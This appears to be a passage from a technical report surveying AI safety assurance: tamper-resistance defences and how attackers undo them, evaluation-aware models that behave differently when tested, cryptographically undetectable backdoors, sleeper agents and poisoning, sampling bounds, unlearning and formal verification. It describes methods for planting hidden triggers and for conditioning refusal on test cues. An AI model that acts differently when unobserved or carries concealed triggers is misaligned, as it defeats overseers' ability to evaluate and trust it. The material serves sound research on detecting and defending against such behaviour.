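The evidence for the defences so far comes from experiments. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) look for a guarantee. They measure resistance by the number of training steps an attacker needs, and try to control this number through the curvature of the loss.

A simple example is a loss with two weights, ½(Lx² + y²), where L is the curvature in the x direction. A training step of size η multiplies x by (1 − ηL) and y by (1 − η). If η is above 2/L, x grows in magnitude at every step and training diverges. When L is 1, a single step of size 1 takes both weights to the minimum. When L is 10,000, the attacker has to use steps of about 0.0001, and halving y takes about 6,900 steps.

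Their method, SpecDef, creates such steep directions without changing the model's outputs. A weight matrix's singular values are the amounts by which it stretches its input in different directions. SpecDef multiplies the largest ones in a few layers by a factor α, then adds a layer after each of those layers to shrink the signal back. This is similar to the rescaling of queries and keys, but more extreme. A moderate rescaling can speed up learning, as it did for the filtered models, but with a large enough α, training diverges at every learning rate high enough to teach the model anything.

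Rosati and colleagues prove that the largest curvature of the loss is at least the largest singular value of a suitable weight matrix, multiplied by factors that depend on the neighbouring layers and how well they line up with it. If those factors aren't zero, a developer can raise the curvature as far as they like by increasing that singular value. Standard results about gradient descent on smooth losses link higher curvature to slower convergence, but they concern the worst loss function with a given curvature, so they don't establish that fine-tuning on a particular dataset will be slow.

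In the experiments, α = 10,000 made training diverge at all five learning rates on a Llama model that had unlearned hazardous biology. Three optimisers that take curvature into account also failed once α was high enough. Training overcame every earlier defence in the comparison at some learning rate. At the learning rate that suited the attacker best, the unprotected model reached 60% on the WMDP biology questions in 10 steps, the RMU model in 23 and the TAR model in 66. TAR therefore slowed the attack more than other defences of the same kind, but 66 steps is still a very small attack.

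SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning, which is a serious drawback for the developer, and it fails against an attacker who knows about it. Rosati and colleagues concede that the simplest way to undo it is to multiply the paired matrices back together. They also prove a more general limit: if the largest singular value in a network of n layers is M, an attacker can reduce it to M^(1/k) by adding at most (k − 1) × n layers. A factor of one billion shrinks to about 178 at k = 4. The defender's factor has to grow exponentially to make the number of layers the attacker must add grow linearly. For a small model with every layer defended, undoing the defence took between four and ten times as many weights, and the slowest case they timed took 7.5 seconds per step instead of 2.7.

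A further theorem shows that, for bounded inputs and activation functions with bounded slopes and curvatures, only changes to the weight matrices can raise the curvature without limit while leaving the outputs almost the same. From this, Rosati and colleagues conclude that controlling the speed of training can't provide security against a determined attacker. The conclusion is sound for methods like SpecDef. TAR deliberately changes the model's outputs on hazardous text, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover it, and the case against TAR rests on the experiments. The analysis doesn't cover attackers who train from scratch or distil the model into a new one, or the separate problem of prompt attacks.

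Li and colleagues offer a different kind of guarantee, an upper bound on how much of a forbidden skill the model can gain in one training step. The bound depends on the size of the attacker's gradient in the directions that matter for that skill. Their defence reduces this gradient by pushing certain units into a range where their output barely responds to their input. The bound is useful for choosing what to suppress, but it covers only one small step of the thousands an attacker can take.

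### Using tampering to predict prompt attacks

A company that only serves its model has a reason to run these tests, even though its users can't touch the weights. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that a model's results under tampering predict how it will fare against prompt attacks that weren't used to make the prediction. The estimates are conservative, meaning that they tend to overstate the success of the prompt attacks.

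This is useful because testers can't try every prompt, whereas fine-tuning and direct edits don't depend on finding the right one. If a little tampering brings out a dangerous skill, the skill was probably only lightly suppressed, and some prompt may bring it out too. With the earlier TAR model, for example, both fine-tuning and a change of question format exposed what the standard test had missed. Kuo and colleagues' results also fit the conservative pattern. Editing the weights of their SEAM model unlocked 73% of harmful requests, while prefilling unlocked only 6%, though the prefilling used a single fixed opening, which is a weak attack.

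The relation is empirical and could fail for new kinds of model or prompt. It also justifies more reassurance when a model resists tampering than alarm when a model doesn't. All 21 models in TamperBench failed under the worst attack, so a pass-or-fail result would give a provider almost no information. The number of steps or examples needed to break a model distinguishes models better, and a provider can measure it before each release without exposing the weights.

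## Models that behave differently when tested

Prompt attacks, fine-tuning and direct edits show how a model behaves while someone is testing it, but a safety claim is usually about how it will behave afterwards. The two can differ because test questions don't look like ordinary ones, or because someone deliberately built the model that way. Cryptographers have shown that a developer can build in a difference that no feasible test will detect and, for certain networks, that no feasible inspection of the weights will detect either.

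### Evaluation awareness

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) calls a model evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on any signal that carries information about whether it is being tested, such as a sentence in the instructions or the format of the questions. This definition is very broad, covering models that are merely fragile as well as models that follow different objectives when tested and when not. It would include the early TAR model whose hazard score depended on the question format, and nearly any other model, since test questions rarely look exactly like ordinary use.

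In this framework, a hypothesis specifies how a model would behave in every possible conversation. The indistinguishability set for a test contains all the hypotheses that would produce the same results as the true one, with the same probabilities. A good score shows that the model belongs to such a set, but not which member it is.

The main theorem has three assumptions:

1. The evaluator sees the model's behaviour only in a finite set of conversations.
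2. The possible hypotheses include some in which behaviour depends on the signal.
3. Two different hypotheses agree on all the conversations in the test and disagree on some others.

It concludes that nobody can use the test results to tell those two hypotheses apart. The proof writes the probability of each transcript as a product of factors. These factors are the same under both hypotheses, so each transcript is equally likely under either.

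The proof doesn't need the second assumption, and the third already contains most of the conclusion. Two models that differ only on one lockpicking question nobody asked would satisfy the theorem, even if neither had any evaluation awareness. As stated, the theorem shows only that a finite test leaves some inputs untested.

Awareness does change which inputs those are. More testing of the same kind will eventually find failures that are scattered among ordinary requests, but it will never find failures that occur only when the signs of a test are missing. Santos-Grueiro simulated this with two agents crossing a grid that contained lava. The bridge always had visible guardrails in the test layouts, but only half the time in later use. One agent was always careful, and the other took a risky shortcut when it saw few guardrails. Over 100,000 test runs each, the careful agent failed 0.009% of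 the time and the other failed 0.008% of the time. In later use, the careful agent failed 0.024% of the time and the other failed 48.4% of the time. A tester who had removed the guardrails from a handful of test layouts would almost certainly have noticed the problem.

A second result is more useful than the theorem because it measures how much the signal matters. Let V be the largest possible difference between the probability of any kind of response in testing and in use, and let I be the mutual information between what the model can observe and which of the two settings it is in. If both settings are equally likely beforehand, then

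V ≤ √(2I).

In the grid example, the guardrails carry about 0.31 bits, so failure rates could differ by up to 79 percentage points. Guaranteeing a difference of at most one point would require a leak below 0.00005 bits, so the tests would have to look almost exactly like real use. The bound applies to overall frequencies, so it gives little protection against a disastrous response that appears once in a million conversations.

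Santos-Grueiro also trained a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, to answer "refuse" when its instructions described an evaluation and "comply" when they described ordinary use. After about 1,500 examples, it chose correctly on every new request. With reworded instructions, it chose correctly in only 459 of 2,880 cases. It answered "refuse" about as often when the rewording described ordinary use (501 times) as when it described an evaluation (458 times), and in two-thirds of cases it gave neither answer. The experiment shows that ordinary fine-tuning can tie a model's behaviour to a sign of testing, although this model had learned to respond to particular wording rather than to recognise tests.

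Santos-Grueiro suggests using a model's internal activations as additional evidence, but does not claim that current tools are good enough to settle the matter. Work in cryptography gives reasons to doubt that any tools could settle it for every model.

### A trigger locked with a signature

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the danger of backdoors with a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on past applications, but not easily whether the company has kept a way to get any application approved by changing a few minor details.

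The company can build one from a digital signature scheme, which has two keys. The owner of the secret key can compute a signature for any message. Anyone with the public key can check whether a signature is valid, but without the secret key nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message. The backdoor works as follows:

1. The company adds a signature check that runs alongside the original model. It treats part of each application as a message and some minor details, such as the last digits of the loan amount, as a signature.
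2. If the signature is invalid, the original model decides.
3. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the model and approves the loan.
4. The company sells customers the right details for their applications, which it computes with the secret key.

Any input on which the altered model differs from the original must contain a valid signature, so a tester who found one without the secret key would have forged a signature. This rules out every efficient query test, including those not yet invented. Suppose forging a signature takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts. A tester who tried a billion inputs a second for the age of the universe would make about 2⁸⁹ attempts and have roughly two chances in a trillion of finding such an input.

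Making the tests resemble real use doesn't help here, because the model behaves differently only when it receives a signal that requires the secret key to produce, and ordinary applications don't contain one. A company that serves the model itself can check for the signal in ordinary software running beside the model, without altering the weights. Bell and colleagues used the same technique to show that queries can't verify private training.

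Someone who reads the altered model's weights might notice the signature check, which Goldwasser and colleagues didn't try to hide. But the weights contain only the public key, so the reader couldn't produce a trigger. Collecting triggers that customers have used wouldn't help either, because each signature is valid for only one message.

### A backdoor that the weights don't reveal

For one type of network, Goldwasser and colleagues went further and hid the existence of the backdoor from people who have all the weights. The network, built from "random Fourier features", has a single hidden layer and classifies an input x by the sign of

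w₁cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + w_m cos(2π(g_m·x + b_m)).

The developer draws the vectors g₁ to g_m at random and never trains them. Training sets only the output weights w.

To plant the backdoor, the developer picks a secret vector k and draws the g vectors so that each product g·k is close to a whole number plus a half, such as 3.5 or −1.5. Adding k to an input then shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses its sign, so the sum changes sign and the classification flips. The developer otherwise follows the standard training procedure exactly, on whatever data the client supplies.

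An inspector who knew k could compute the products and see them bunched at regular intervals. Along any unrelated direction, the vectors look like ordinary random ones. An inspector who doesn't know k therefore has to find one direction in a space with very many dimensions, and looking for unusual variance won't reveal it. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an efficient way to distinguish the two kinds of network would also solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard. Even a proof that the developer ran the right training program on the right data would not help the client, unless it also covered the random numbers the program used.

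This backdoor is easier to steal than the signature version. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get k, which works on every other input.

Goldwasser and colleagues show that fine-tuning a model can fail to disrupt a hidden backdoor. They convert any network into one that gradient descent never changes, whatever it is trained on, because every slope is zero, as in the two-weight network that started at (0, 0). The new network has the same outputs as the original, a similar size and one extra layer. A client who noticed that training had no effect would have good reason to be suspicious, though. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the Fourier backdoor can also be made to survive fine-tuning.

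### The hardness assumptions in December 2026

These results depend on unproved assumptions about which problems are hard to solve, and AI systems have recently weakened some of the assumptions used in cryptography. The signature backdoor needs one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but said that the newer post-quantum standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected. The backdoor can use almost any signature scheme, so breaking some schemes doesn't refute the general result, though it could expose a backdoor that used a broken scheme.

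The Fourier backdoor relies on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains why these problems are believed to be hard. An efficient method for solving typical cases of a related problem, Learning With Errors, would also give an efficient quantum method for solving the hardest cases of certain lattice problems.

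In November, Anthropic published a new quantum attack on some lattices with extra algebraic structure. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), some of whose members saw the work in advance, assessed it in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Against the current standards, the attack needs vastly more computation than earlier attacks, which were already far from feasible. Anthropic reported no better attack on unstructured lattices, and CIRG thinks other results in the same work strengthen the case for them. The Fourier backdoor's proof uses arbitrary lattices, without the extra structure, so its assumption still stands.

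Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) gives the same account of the lattice results. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so CIRG's assessment is probably better evidence.

The 2022 paper also has a version for networks that use ReLUs, a more common type of unit. This version relies on the assumed difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern that involves only a few coordinates of noisy data. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (May 2026), which came before the autumn's results, still relied on this assumption.

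### How far this is from a language model

| Backdoor | Who can't detect it | Networks covered |
|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Anyone limited to feasible numbers of queries | Any classifier |
| Random Fourier features or random ReLU | Anyone with the weights and feasible computing power | One hidden layer, with random weights that training leaves alone |
| Frozen random first layer | Anyone with the weights, apart from a small chance | Deep networks that meet three conditions |
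| Obfuscated programs | Anyone with the weights and feasible computing power | Language models too, but the method is impractical |

Training changes every layer of a language model. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* points out that nobody has a formula for the distribution of a trained model's weights, so there is no clear standard for what an honest model looks like. The 2022 proof needs such a standard, so it doesn't cover backdoors in language models, though they may still be hard to find.

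The Fourier backdoor is also limited because it gives the developer no exclusive power. According to Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, someone without the secret key can efficiently find alterations at least as effective as the ones the key provides.

Bogdanov and colleagues avoid this problem and extend the idea to deep networks. Their first layer is a frozen random matrix that compresses n input numbers into m. The later layers can't stretch or shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range. The developer knows a secret vector z, and adding z to any input leaves the output almost unchanged. Under standard lattice assumptions, nobody else can feasibly find two inputs whose outputs are nearly as close.

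The weights of the honest and backdoored networks have almost the same distribution. If the first layer compresses n numbers into m, the gap between the two distributions is about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. In the terms used for certified deletion, ε is zero and δ is this gap. With 10,000 numbers compressed into 100, the gap is about 0.1, so even an inspector with unlimited computing power would identify the backdoored network only about 55% of the time.

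The honest networks contain such vectors too, but nobody knows them. Two nearly identical distributions can differ in this important way because the backdoor consists of what the developer knows, which no test of the weights can measure. Certified deletion has the same limit, since it doesn't cover someone who kept the old weights.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A client who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to disable it, just as people wash their hands without being able to see germs. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) uses this comparison and illustrates the method with a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u and asks the program for x + u, then y − u, then the sum of those two answers. If the program is right each time, u cancels out and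 the result is x + y.

All three answers are right about 61% of the time. If the user repeats this 101 times with new random numbers and takes the majority answer, the result is right about 99% of the time. The user doesn't need to know which inputs are faulty, and the method works even if x + y is one of them.

The method works because, for sums, the answer to a chosen question can be worked out from the answers to random ones. Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results when the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain yes-or-no functions, including shallow decision trees. These conditions apply to the correct answers, not the model, so a dishonest developer can't violate them. The defence needs only queries, so it can be used without the weights, even to remove a backdoor that couldn't be detected by inspecting them.

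Nobody has found such a structure for most of what language models do. For example, no known method can decide whether a model should help with a request by combining its answers to other, random requests. A simpler defence, from the 2022 paper, adds random noise to each input and averages the answers. It works only if the trigger changes the input less than the noise does, and a developer who knows the noise level can design a larger trigger.

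### Looking inside language models

In *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), Anthropic researchers used training data to give language models backdoors and found that these could survive later safety training. In a follow-up the same year, *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, they reported that linear probes on the activations could detect when such a model was about to misbehave. They warned that the probes' success might be a by-product of how they had trained the models. Such a probe is also more useful for monitoring than for inspection, because it uses the activations from a particular input, and an inspector who doesn't have the trigger may never produce the activations the probe detects.

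*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a more general reason for hope about backdoors introduced only through the labels on a model's training examples. Suppose an attacker teaches a model a trigger rule with 10,000 examples labelled as triggers or ordinary inputs. A defender with 10,000 labelled examples of the same kind would learn the rule through the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't teach it to the model either.

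Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the rule depended on one secret position in the list, the attacker's models separated new triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's with 85% to 93%. When the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret multipliers, both stayed at about 50%, which is chance. The attacker's models had memorised many of their training examples but hadn't learned the rule.

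The defender still needs examples of triggers, and an attacker can make those very rare. In another experiment, Kaneko used an existing method to search the attacked model's weights for likely triggers, then labelled them by running the model. The rule required all of its secret phrases to appear together. For one or two phrases, this worked as well as having the true labels. For three to eight, it took about three times as many examples, and for ten it usually failed within the 10,000 examples allowed. The search also looked for inputs that made one known sentence more likely, so an inspector who doesn't know the hidden behaviour would have a much harder task.

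The proof doesn't cover a developer who writes the weights directly or manipulates the random numbers used in training. Kaneko cites work by Draguns and co-authors (2024), who built cryptographic circuits into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, so that even people with the weights can't feasibly trigger the hidden behaviour. An inspector who finds nothing in a model's weights therefore has to know how the developer produced them before deciding how reassuring that result is. The inspector can't learn this from the weights themselves, as Thudi and colleagues showed for deletion.

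## Certifying outputs by sampling and by proof

The signature backdoor shows that queries alone can't establish how a model behaves on every input. Developers can still certify claims about outputs in two ways. They can test a random sample and calculate an upper limit on the failure rate, which holds for requests like those in the sample. Or they can use the weights to prove a claim about all inputs, though so far this works only for small networks or small ranges of input.

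### What a clean test establishes

Suppose a developer draws n requests at random and the model handles all of them safely. If the model's true failure rate is p, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 1,000 clean trials the limit is 0.3%, which would still allow 30,000 failures in ten million similar requests. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about three million clean trials.

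The rule is a special case of the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard method that also handles samples with failures. One failure in 1,000 trials raises the upper limit to about 0.47%. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues apply the interval to language models in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026). They also calculate a lower limit and split the allowance for error between the two, so at 95% confidence their upper limit for a sample with no failures is about 3.7/n.

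The calculation assumes independent trials, a model that nobody adjusts in response to the results, and a grader who recognises every failure. If the 1,000 requests are 20 questions, each asked in 50 wordings, the sample may provide little more evidence than 20 independent trials, for which the limit is 14%. If the grader misses half the failures, the limit doubles. A model that recognises tests may also behave differently after testing.

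Sampled requests differ most from the requests an adversary chooses. If no request is more than w times as common in use as in the distribution sampled for testing, the failure rate in use is at most w times the rate in that distribution. When ordinary users change what they ask about, w may be small. But a jailbreak that would turn up once in a billion sampled requests can make up all of an attacker's traffic, which makes w a billion and the bound too loose to be useful.

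### Exact probabilities for a single prompt

Nazeri and colleagues also use the model's own next-token probabilities to find limits that don't depend on a confidence level. For a fixed prompt, the possible answers form a tree in which each branch adds a token, and an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities along its path. The total probability of the harmful answers found is a lower limit on the true probability of harm. To find these answers faster, they push the model's activations in a direction associated with harmful responses. If they choose the direction badly, they find fewer harmful answers, but the limit stays valid.

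Their example also shows how narrow a clean test can be. Ordinary sampling from one model and one prompt found no harmful answers at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0. (Temperature controls how random the model's choices are.)

A lower limit on the probability of harm can refute a claim of safety but can't support one. *BEAVER* (2025) calculates both lower and upper limits for a single prompt, again by exploring the tree. Showing that harm is rare this way requires accounting for nearly all of the probability of harmless answers, which is hard when answers are long. If the most likely token had a probability of 90% at every step, the most likely 100-token answer would have a probability of only 0.0027%.

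### Defining unlearning by outputs

Alkhatib and colleagues, who object to indistinguishability from a retrained model, propose a statistical limit on outputs in its place. A grading function scores each output, and outputs that score above a threshold are admissible. An unlearned model must satisfy

Pr[admissible output on retained data] ≥ 1 − α, and

Pr[inadmissible output on forgotten data] ≥ β.

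With α = 0.05 and β = 0.95, the model must do well on at least 95% of ordinary questions and fail on at least 95% of questions about the forgotten material. The definition doesn't involve a retrained model, so nobody has to train one. The developer can meet it by changing the weights, adding a filter, or both. Anyone with labelled examples can check it by sending queries.

The same grade applies to both kinds of data, so it has to measure something the developer wants on retained data and doesn't want on forgotten data, such as a correct and complete answer. Alkhatib and colleagues also suggest grading for toxicity or bias, but if "admissible" means "not toxic", the second condition requires the model to be toxic on forgotten data. A plain limit on the failure rate makes more sense for such harms.

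They propose to certify the two rates with the method of *Learn then Test* (2021), which chooses among settings of a model that someone has already trained. Suppose a developer's filter has ten levels of strictness, and the developer wants a failure rate of at most 1%:

1. For each level, the developer starts from the assumption that the failure rate is above 1%.
2. The developer runs the filtered model on fresh labelled examples and calculates how likely such a good result would be if the assumption were true.
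3. The developer keeps only the levels for which this probability is very small. Ten levels give ten chances of a lucky pass, so for 95% confidence overall, a simple rule is to require 0.5% for each level instead of 5%.

A level then needs 528 examples without a failure to pass, compared with 299 if the developer had picked a single level in advance.

In the standard version, described in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), the adjustable setting changes the predictor but not the definition of a bad result. Alkhatib and colleagues instead put the adjustable threshold in the definition of an admissible output. A developer could then meet α and β by choosing a threshold that relaxes what counts as a failure, so an auditor should insist that the threshold be fixed first.

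### Conformal prediction

Alkhatib and colleagues' main worked case uses conformal prediction, which replaces a classifier's single answer with a set of labels that contains the right one at a chosen rate. For a 95% rate:

1. The developer sets aside 99 labelled images that the classifier didn't train on.
2. For each image, the developer computes a score, for example 1 minus the probability the classifier gives to the true label. A high score means that the classifier found the truth surprising.
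3. The developer sorts the scores and takes the 95th smallest as the cut-off. Suppose it is 0.9.
4. For a new image, the prediction set contains every label with a score of at most 0.9, which means every label the classifier considers at least 10% likely.

If the new image comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95, in which case the set contains the true label. The guarantee holds even for a bad classifier, because its sets are larger. But the guarantee is an average over images, so the sets can miss the true label much more often on a rare kind of image.

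In conformal unlearning, the prediction sets must contain the true label at least 1 − α of the time on retained data and miss it at least β of the time on forgotten data.

### What a retrained model still produces

Alkhatib and colleagues argue for dropping the retrained model as a standard, partly on the evidence of CommonCanvas-XL-C, an image generator whose developers trained it only on photographs with Creative Commons licences. Asked for SpongeBob SquarePants, it drew a figure with yellow skin, two front teeth, a white shirt and a tie. It also produced recognisable versions of Spider-Man, Mickey Mouse, Darth Vader and Iron Man. CommonCanvas-XL-C is a real model that behaves much as the Spiderman thought experiment at the start of the report predicted.

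The model's training wasn't completely free of the characters, though. Alkhatib and colleagues print licensed photographs from the training data that they label as instances of the characters, and they think the model probably learned from features in such photographs. Their statement about training from scratch also covers only the network that generates images, so the component that reads the prompt may have learned elsewhere what SpongeBob looks like. The example shows that removing copyrighted images isn't enough to stop a model from drawing the characters, but not what would happen if the forget set also included every photograph of someone in a Spider-Man costume.

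Their Harry Potter example doesn't bear on retraining, because it tested a public Llama 2 model from which Microsoft had tried to remove the books by approximate unlearning. When they described Quidditch, the broomstick sport from the novels, the model answered "Quaffle", the name of one of the balls, and attributed the game to Terry Pratchett. This leftover knowledge may only mean that the unlearning method worked poorly.

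The other evidence about retraining comes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Retraining without the forget set lowered a classifier's accuracy on that set from 84% to 33%. Yet its prediction sets, built for a 5% miss rate, missed the true label only about 8% of the time, up from 6% before retraining. (The table prints these rates as 0.08 and 0.06 and labels them percentages, but they make sense only as fractions.) Earlier researchers called this "fake unlearning".

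That name seems unfair because the comparison leaves out the size of the prediction sets. A less certain classifier usually gets larger sets, and a set of fifty labels that happens to include the right one is not very informative. The fall in accuracy suggests that the classifier got much worse.

Requiring more misses than retraining produces can also create a privacy problem. If a retrained model misses 8% of the excluded images and the developer's model misses 95%, someone who tries an image can make a good guess about whether it was on the forget list. Alkhatib and colleagues rule out returning a fixed answer for forgotten inputs for this reason. They suggest treating the risk that someone identifies a training example as another output to control, but a high β makes that risk harder to control.

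### Law, risk measures and adversaries

Alkhatib and colleagues answer three objections to their proposal. One is that data-protection law, such as the European Union's GDPR, mostly regulates how organisations process personal data, so a limit on outputs may not satisfy someone entitled to have their data removed. They reply that people want unlearning for other reasons too, and that research on weights should deal with the legal requirement. They thus concede the objection for deletion requests, which were the original reason for unlearning.

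Another objection is that the developer must choose a grading function in advance, whereas indistinguishability covers every risk at once. One reply is that an explicit choice makes the target clear, and that indistinguishability only hides the choice. The first point is persuasive, but certified deletion limits how far any test result can differ from a retrained model's, which a grading function can't do. For example, a developer who grades answers only for names and addresses doesn't learn whether the model reveals medical histories.

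They take the objection about adversaries most seriously, accepting that someone who probes the forgotten material may send inputs unlike the calibration data. They point to versions of conformal prediction that tolerate such shifts. These help when someone can estimate or limit the shift, but an attacker searching for the worst prompt has no reason to stay within the limit. Even without a shift, β = 0.95 lets one attempt in twenty succeed. With twenty independent attempts, an attacker would have up to a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

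Alkhatib and colleagues treat controlling outputs and stopping adversaries from reconstructing training examples from the weights as separate goals, which they call "necessary and complementary". They don't claim that output control protects released weights. Someone who downloads a model can remove its filter or fine-tune it, and the certificate doesn't apply to the modified model.

### Why exact proofs are hard

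A model's weights determine its output probabilities for every input, so a claim about all inputs is a mathematical statement that someone could in principle prove. Such a proof would account for adversarial prompts, models that behave differently when tested, and even the signature backdoor. The verifier wouldn't have to find the backdoor's trigger, because a false claim has no valid proof.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studies networks of ReLUs, units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. If we fix which units are on and which are off, the network is linear, and standard methods can quickly check whether any input in a region gives a forbidden output. But n units can have 2ⁿ on-off patterns, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

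Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Their proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. Each condition in the puzzle involves three variables, for example "A is true, or B is true, or C is false". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the unit max(0, c − a − b) outputs 1 when this condition fails and 0 when it holds. The network has one such unit per condition, so an input of 0s and 1s that makes them all output 0 solves the puzzle. Extra units have to rule out inputs between 0 and 1, because setting every variable to one half would otherwise make all the condition units output 0 for any puzzle. A general method for verifying networks would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle.

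This result is about the worst case, and many real networks are easier to verify. Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, considers both states of a unit only when it has to. They tested it on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs. For 42 of them, the program proved that the network never reports "clear of conflict" in specified situations with another aircraft directly ahead. These proofs took about eight hours in total and 52,080 case splits. Another property took 110 hours to check for 41 networks, and the program ran out of time on four more. Reluplex also found an input on which one network gave inconsistent advice.

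Most of their robustness results were local, meaning that small changes to one particular input wouldn't change the network's advice. Proving this for all inputs requires comparing two copies of the network, and they managed it only for small networks.

### Verification in 2026

Current tools first estimate the range of values each unit can take, layer by layer, and check whether the worst output these ranges allow is acceptable. The ranges can be too wide. If two units carry the same number x, between 0 and 1, and the output is their difference, simple ranges allow anything from −1 to 1, although the answer is always 0. Better tools track how units depend on one another and split the problem into cases when the ranges are still too wide.

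The annual competition for such tools shows how much they have improved. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the best tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 by proof and 1,182 by counterexample. Vibecheck, which its developers describe as "vibe-coded" (written by an AI from their instructions), came second with 3,108. The problems still include the drone networks, now with a time limit of about two minutes each.

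The largest network named in the competition, an image classifier, has 138 million weights, but the claims about it concern small changes to particular images, sometimes to a single pixel. Two vision transformers, the closest in design to a language model, have at most 76,000 weights. Their designers cut layers and attention heads to make verification feasible, and the claims allow each pixel to change by only 1/255 of its range. Another problem set tests whether a classifier still recognises a medical question after rewording. The verified part has about 4,000 weights and takes as input 30 numbers that summarise the sentence, but the language model that produces those numbers is not verified.

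Verifiers can also be wrong. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 results that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check.

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) describes existing approaches for language models as relying mainly on probing and testing. Proof is difficult because the models are large and because the property to be proved is hard to specify. A collision-avoidance rule can be stated in numbers, but nobody has a formula for "harmful". A proof that used a second model to judge harm would establish only that the second model never classifies the first model's outputs as harmful.

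### Compact proofs

Someone who understands how a network works may be able to prove more with less computation. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested this idea on 151 one-layer transformers in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Each transformer reads four numbers between 0 and 63 and has to return the largest. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to run them all, and doing so gives an exact but very long proof.

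The team found that the models attend more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copy the numbers they attend to. Because attention takes a weighted average, a model that is correct on certain simpler sequences made from the same numbers must also be correct on the full sequence. The simpler sequences contain at most three different numbers, so there are far fewer to check. Shorter proofs replace parts of the model with approximations and assume the worst-case error.

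| Proof | Average accuracy proved | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | about 140 trillion |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 95.3% | about 34 million |
| Also approximate parts of the model | 70.2% | about 2 million |
| The same, without tracking a shared variable | 34.9% | about 2 million |

Checking the simpler sequences makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the proven accuracy by less than five percentage points. The drop in the last row has the same cause as in the earlier x − x example. Taking the worst case of each part separately lets one variable have two values at once. Some variants proved only that accuracy was above 0.0003%.

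These are limits on average accuracy, so they don't protect against someone who picks the inputs. Even the 95.3% proof leaves about 790,000 sequences on which the model might be wrong. Gross and colleagues also found that small errors from several approximated matrices could, in the worst case, combine into one far larger than the real error. They suspect that often no short explanation exists for why errors in a network don't build up this way, which would be a serious obstacle for models with many layers.

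Another obstacle is that a person has to devise the proof for each model. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate this with crosscoders, which describe a model's activations in many layers using one shared list of features. Its experiments include a language model with 33 million weights that writes simple children's stories. The method gives informative limits within certain single layers, but its limits for a whole model are too loose to be useful. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) combines the two lines of work by using verifiers to find the parts of a vision network responsible for a behaviour, with guarantees over a continuous range of inputs.

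### Recovering weights from outputs

A network's weights determine its outputs, and Rolnick and Körding (2019) showed in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* that a ReLU network's weights can often be recovered just by querying it. The output changes linearly with the input until a unit switches on or off, at which point the slope changes.

A network with one unit that computes 3 × max(0, 2x − 4) outputs zero up to x = 2, and then its output rises with a slope of 6. The bend shows that the unit switches on at x = 2, and the slope shows that its incoming and outgoing weights multiply to 6. The outputs can't show whether those weights are 2 and 3 or 1 and 6, because 6 × max(0, x − 2) is the same function.

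With more inputs, the bends caused by first-layer units lie along flat surfaces, and the equation of each surface gives that unit's weights up to scale. The surfaces for later units bend where they cross those of earlier ones, and the size of the bend gives the weight between the two units. Rolnick and Körding prove that under certain conditions this recovers everything except the order of the units in each layer and the scale of each unit. In experiments, they very accurately recovered the first layer of networks with up to four layers and most of the second layer of two-layer networks.

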